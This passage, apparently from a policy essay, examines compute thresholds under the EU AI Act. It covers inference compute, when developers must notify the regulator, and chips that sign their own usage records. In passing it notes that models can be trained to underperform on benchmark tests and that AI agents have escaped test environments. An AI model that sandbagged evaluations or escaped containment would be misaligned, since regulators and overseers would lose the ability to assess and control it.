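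This is a good argument for using compute to decide which models to examine first, but a poor one for using it to measure danger, since the Commission would have to find the capable small models by some other means. Some of the evidence that Erben and colleagues cite also supports Hooker's argument. In one experiment, researchers raised a small model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68% with about 2% more training compute.

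Other defenders of thresholds make similarly limited claims. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should not determine whether a developer may go ahead with something risky, and approves of the AI Act mainly because it uses compute as a filter. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because regulators can use both. They see promise in effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training method.

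But a better proxy would be harder to audit. No log records how efficient a training method is, so a verifier of effective compute would have to judge the method as well as count operations. Hooker proposes an index that combines several measures of risk, and a threshold that adjusts to the models released each year. Benchmark scores could be part of such an index, but developers can train a model to underperform on tests, and nobody can run the tests before the model exists.

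### Compute used after training

A model can often give better answers if it uses more compute on each question, for instance by reasoning for longer or by choosing the best of many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing compute thresholds and finds that none of them counts this inference compute. An emissions law with the same gap would count the CO2 from building a power station but not the CO2 from the coal it later burns.

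*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simple hypothesis about the trade-off, in which doubling the training compute and halving the inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Performance then depends on the product of the two:

$$\text{Performance} = f(C_{\text{training}} \times C_{\text{inference}})$$

*Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute per question. Under the hypothesis, that model would need 100 times as much inference compute. A 200-billion-parameter model takes about one second to produce a 1,000-token answer on an H100 at 40% utilisation, so an answer using 100 times the compute would take about 100 seconds and cost around €0.06. Someone who wanted a single dangerous answer could easily afford that, while a company with millions of users might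 not.

The trade-off is unlikely to be so regular in practice. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that measured performance depends on both the amount of extra computation and how a model uses it. It recommends that evaluators report capability over a range of inference compute, because a single score can mislead. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include inference.

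Erben and colleagues would leave inference compute out of thresholds for developers because, they argue, downstream users are the ones who adopt inference techniques. This is only partly true, since developers such as OpenAI build long reasoning into their own products. An audit of training compute could therefore count every operation correctly and still reveal little about what the model can do in use.

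### When a regulator needs the figure

The EU can wait until the year is over to verify emissions because an operator that surrendered too few allowances can make up the difference later, and the delay hardly affects the climate. An audit of training compute that came this late could be too late to prevent harm, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its parameters. Harm can also occur before release, as when AI agents escaped their test environments.

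A safety regulator therefore wants the compute figure early, when the developer knows it least well. Erben and colleagues weigh the six possible notification points mentioned earlier as follows:

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | The most compute it could use | Very uncertain |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Approximate model size and amount of data | Still uncertain |
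| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A tested design | The method may change |
| Commitment of chips | Up to 2 weeks before | The final configuration | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | The first measurements | The developer has already committed its resources |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | The final figure | Too late for prevention |

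They prefer the commitment of chips, but in their summary they recommend a first notification three to four weeks before training, which is earlier than the table's timing for that commitment. They also call for a fuller report after training and another once the model is final.

The AI Act allows two weeks for notification, which could cover most of a short training run. Suppose that, in the 20-day version of the invented run, the developer commits its chips two days before training starts. It could lawfully wait until day 12 to notify the Commission, by which time it would have performed about 6.6 × 10^24 of the planned 1.11 × 10^25 operations.

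Some developers may also move to continuous training, updating a model without a clear start or end. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer should notify the regulator when it adopts a plan that would cross the threshold within a set period. Emissions rules avoid this difficulty because plants report by calendar year, even if they run without stopping.

### Where compute is easier to audit

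Compute is in some ways easier to audit than emissions. The EU ETS covers thousands of plants. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that only a handful of developers work at the frontier of AI, and that each spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The number of models above any fixed compute threshold will grow, but a regulator could still know each developer individually.

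The chips also come from a few suppliers, which a regulator could watch, whereas no emissions regulator could monitor every furnace by watching a few furnace makers. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000, so rules for those chips would barely affect the rest of the electronics industry.

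Unlike an inspector checking last year's combustion, a compute verifier can repeat part of a training run from the developer's digital records. The verifier also doesn't need the kind of baseline that undermined so many offset credits.

### Chips that sign their own records

Because so few companies make AI chips, a regulator could in principle have the chips themselves produce records that their owners cannot alter. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe one such system:

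1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, which can see the data and instructions that enter and leave the chip.
2. The second processor checks the work and signs a record of it with a secret key.
3. The processors in a cluster combine their records into a single claim, for instance that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train.
4. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the key, so the chip can no longer sign anything.

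This would suit a threshold well, because the regulator needs to know only whether a training run exceeds it. The developer wouldn't have to reveal the run's exact total compute or anything about its methods.

On-chip metering isn't ready to use. Ansari classes it as technically plausible but without a working prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to get it into enough chips. If work started in late 2026, that process would finish between 2032 and 2034. H100s already contain counters that record their operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari thinks the counters could help with domestic regulation in the near term if data centres cooperate, but he rates them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

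Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version of the sealed processor, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest building on confidential computing, a security feature that lets some current chips prove certain facts about how they are set up. The first systems might have to rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical protection. O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to tampering, the privacy of chip owners, cost and the variety of cluster designs among the problems engineers still have to solve.

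Even a perfect signature would fix only the second premise. It would show that nobody had altered the count, but not which of the counted operations the law includes. For example, it would not show whether a quarter of them were recomputation. It also would not cover chips without the mechanism, and developers will own millions of those for years. Ansari adds that requiring the mechanism is feasible only because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and that this concentration may not last much longer than the mechanism takes to develop.
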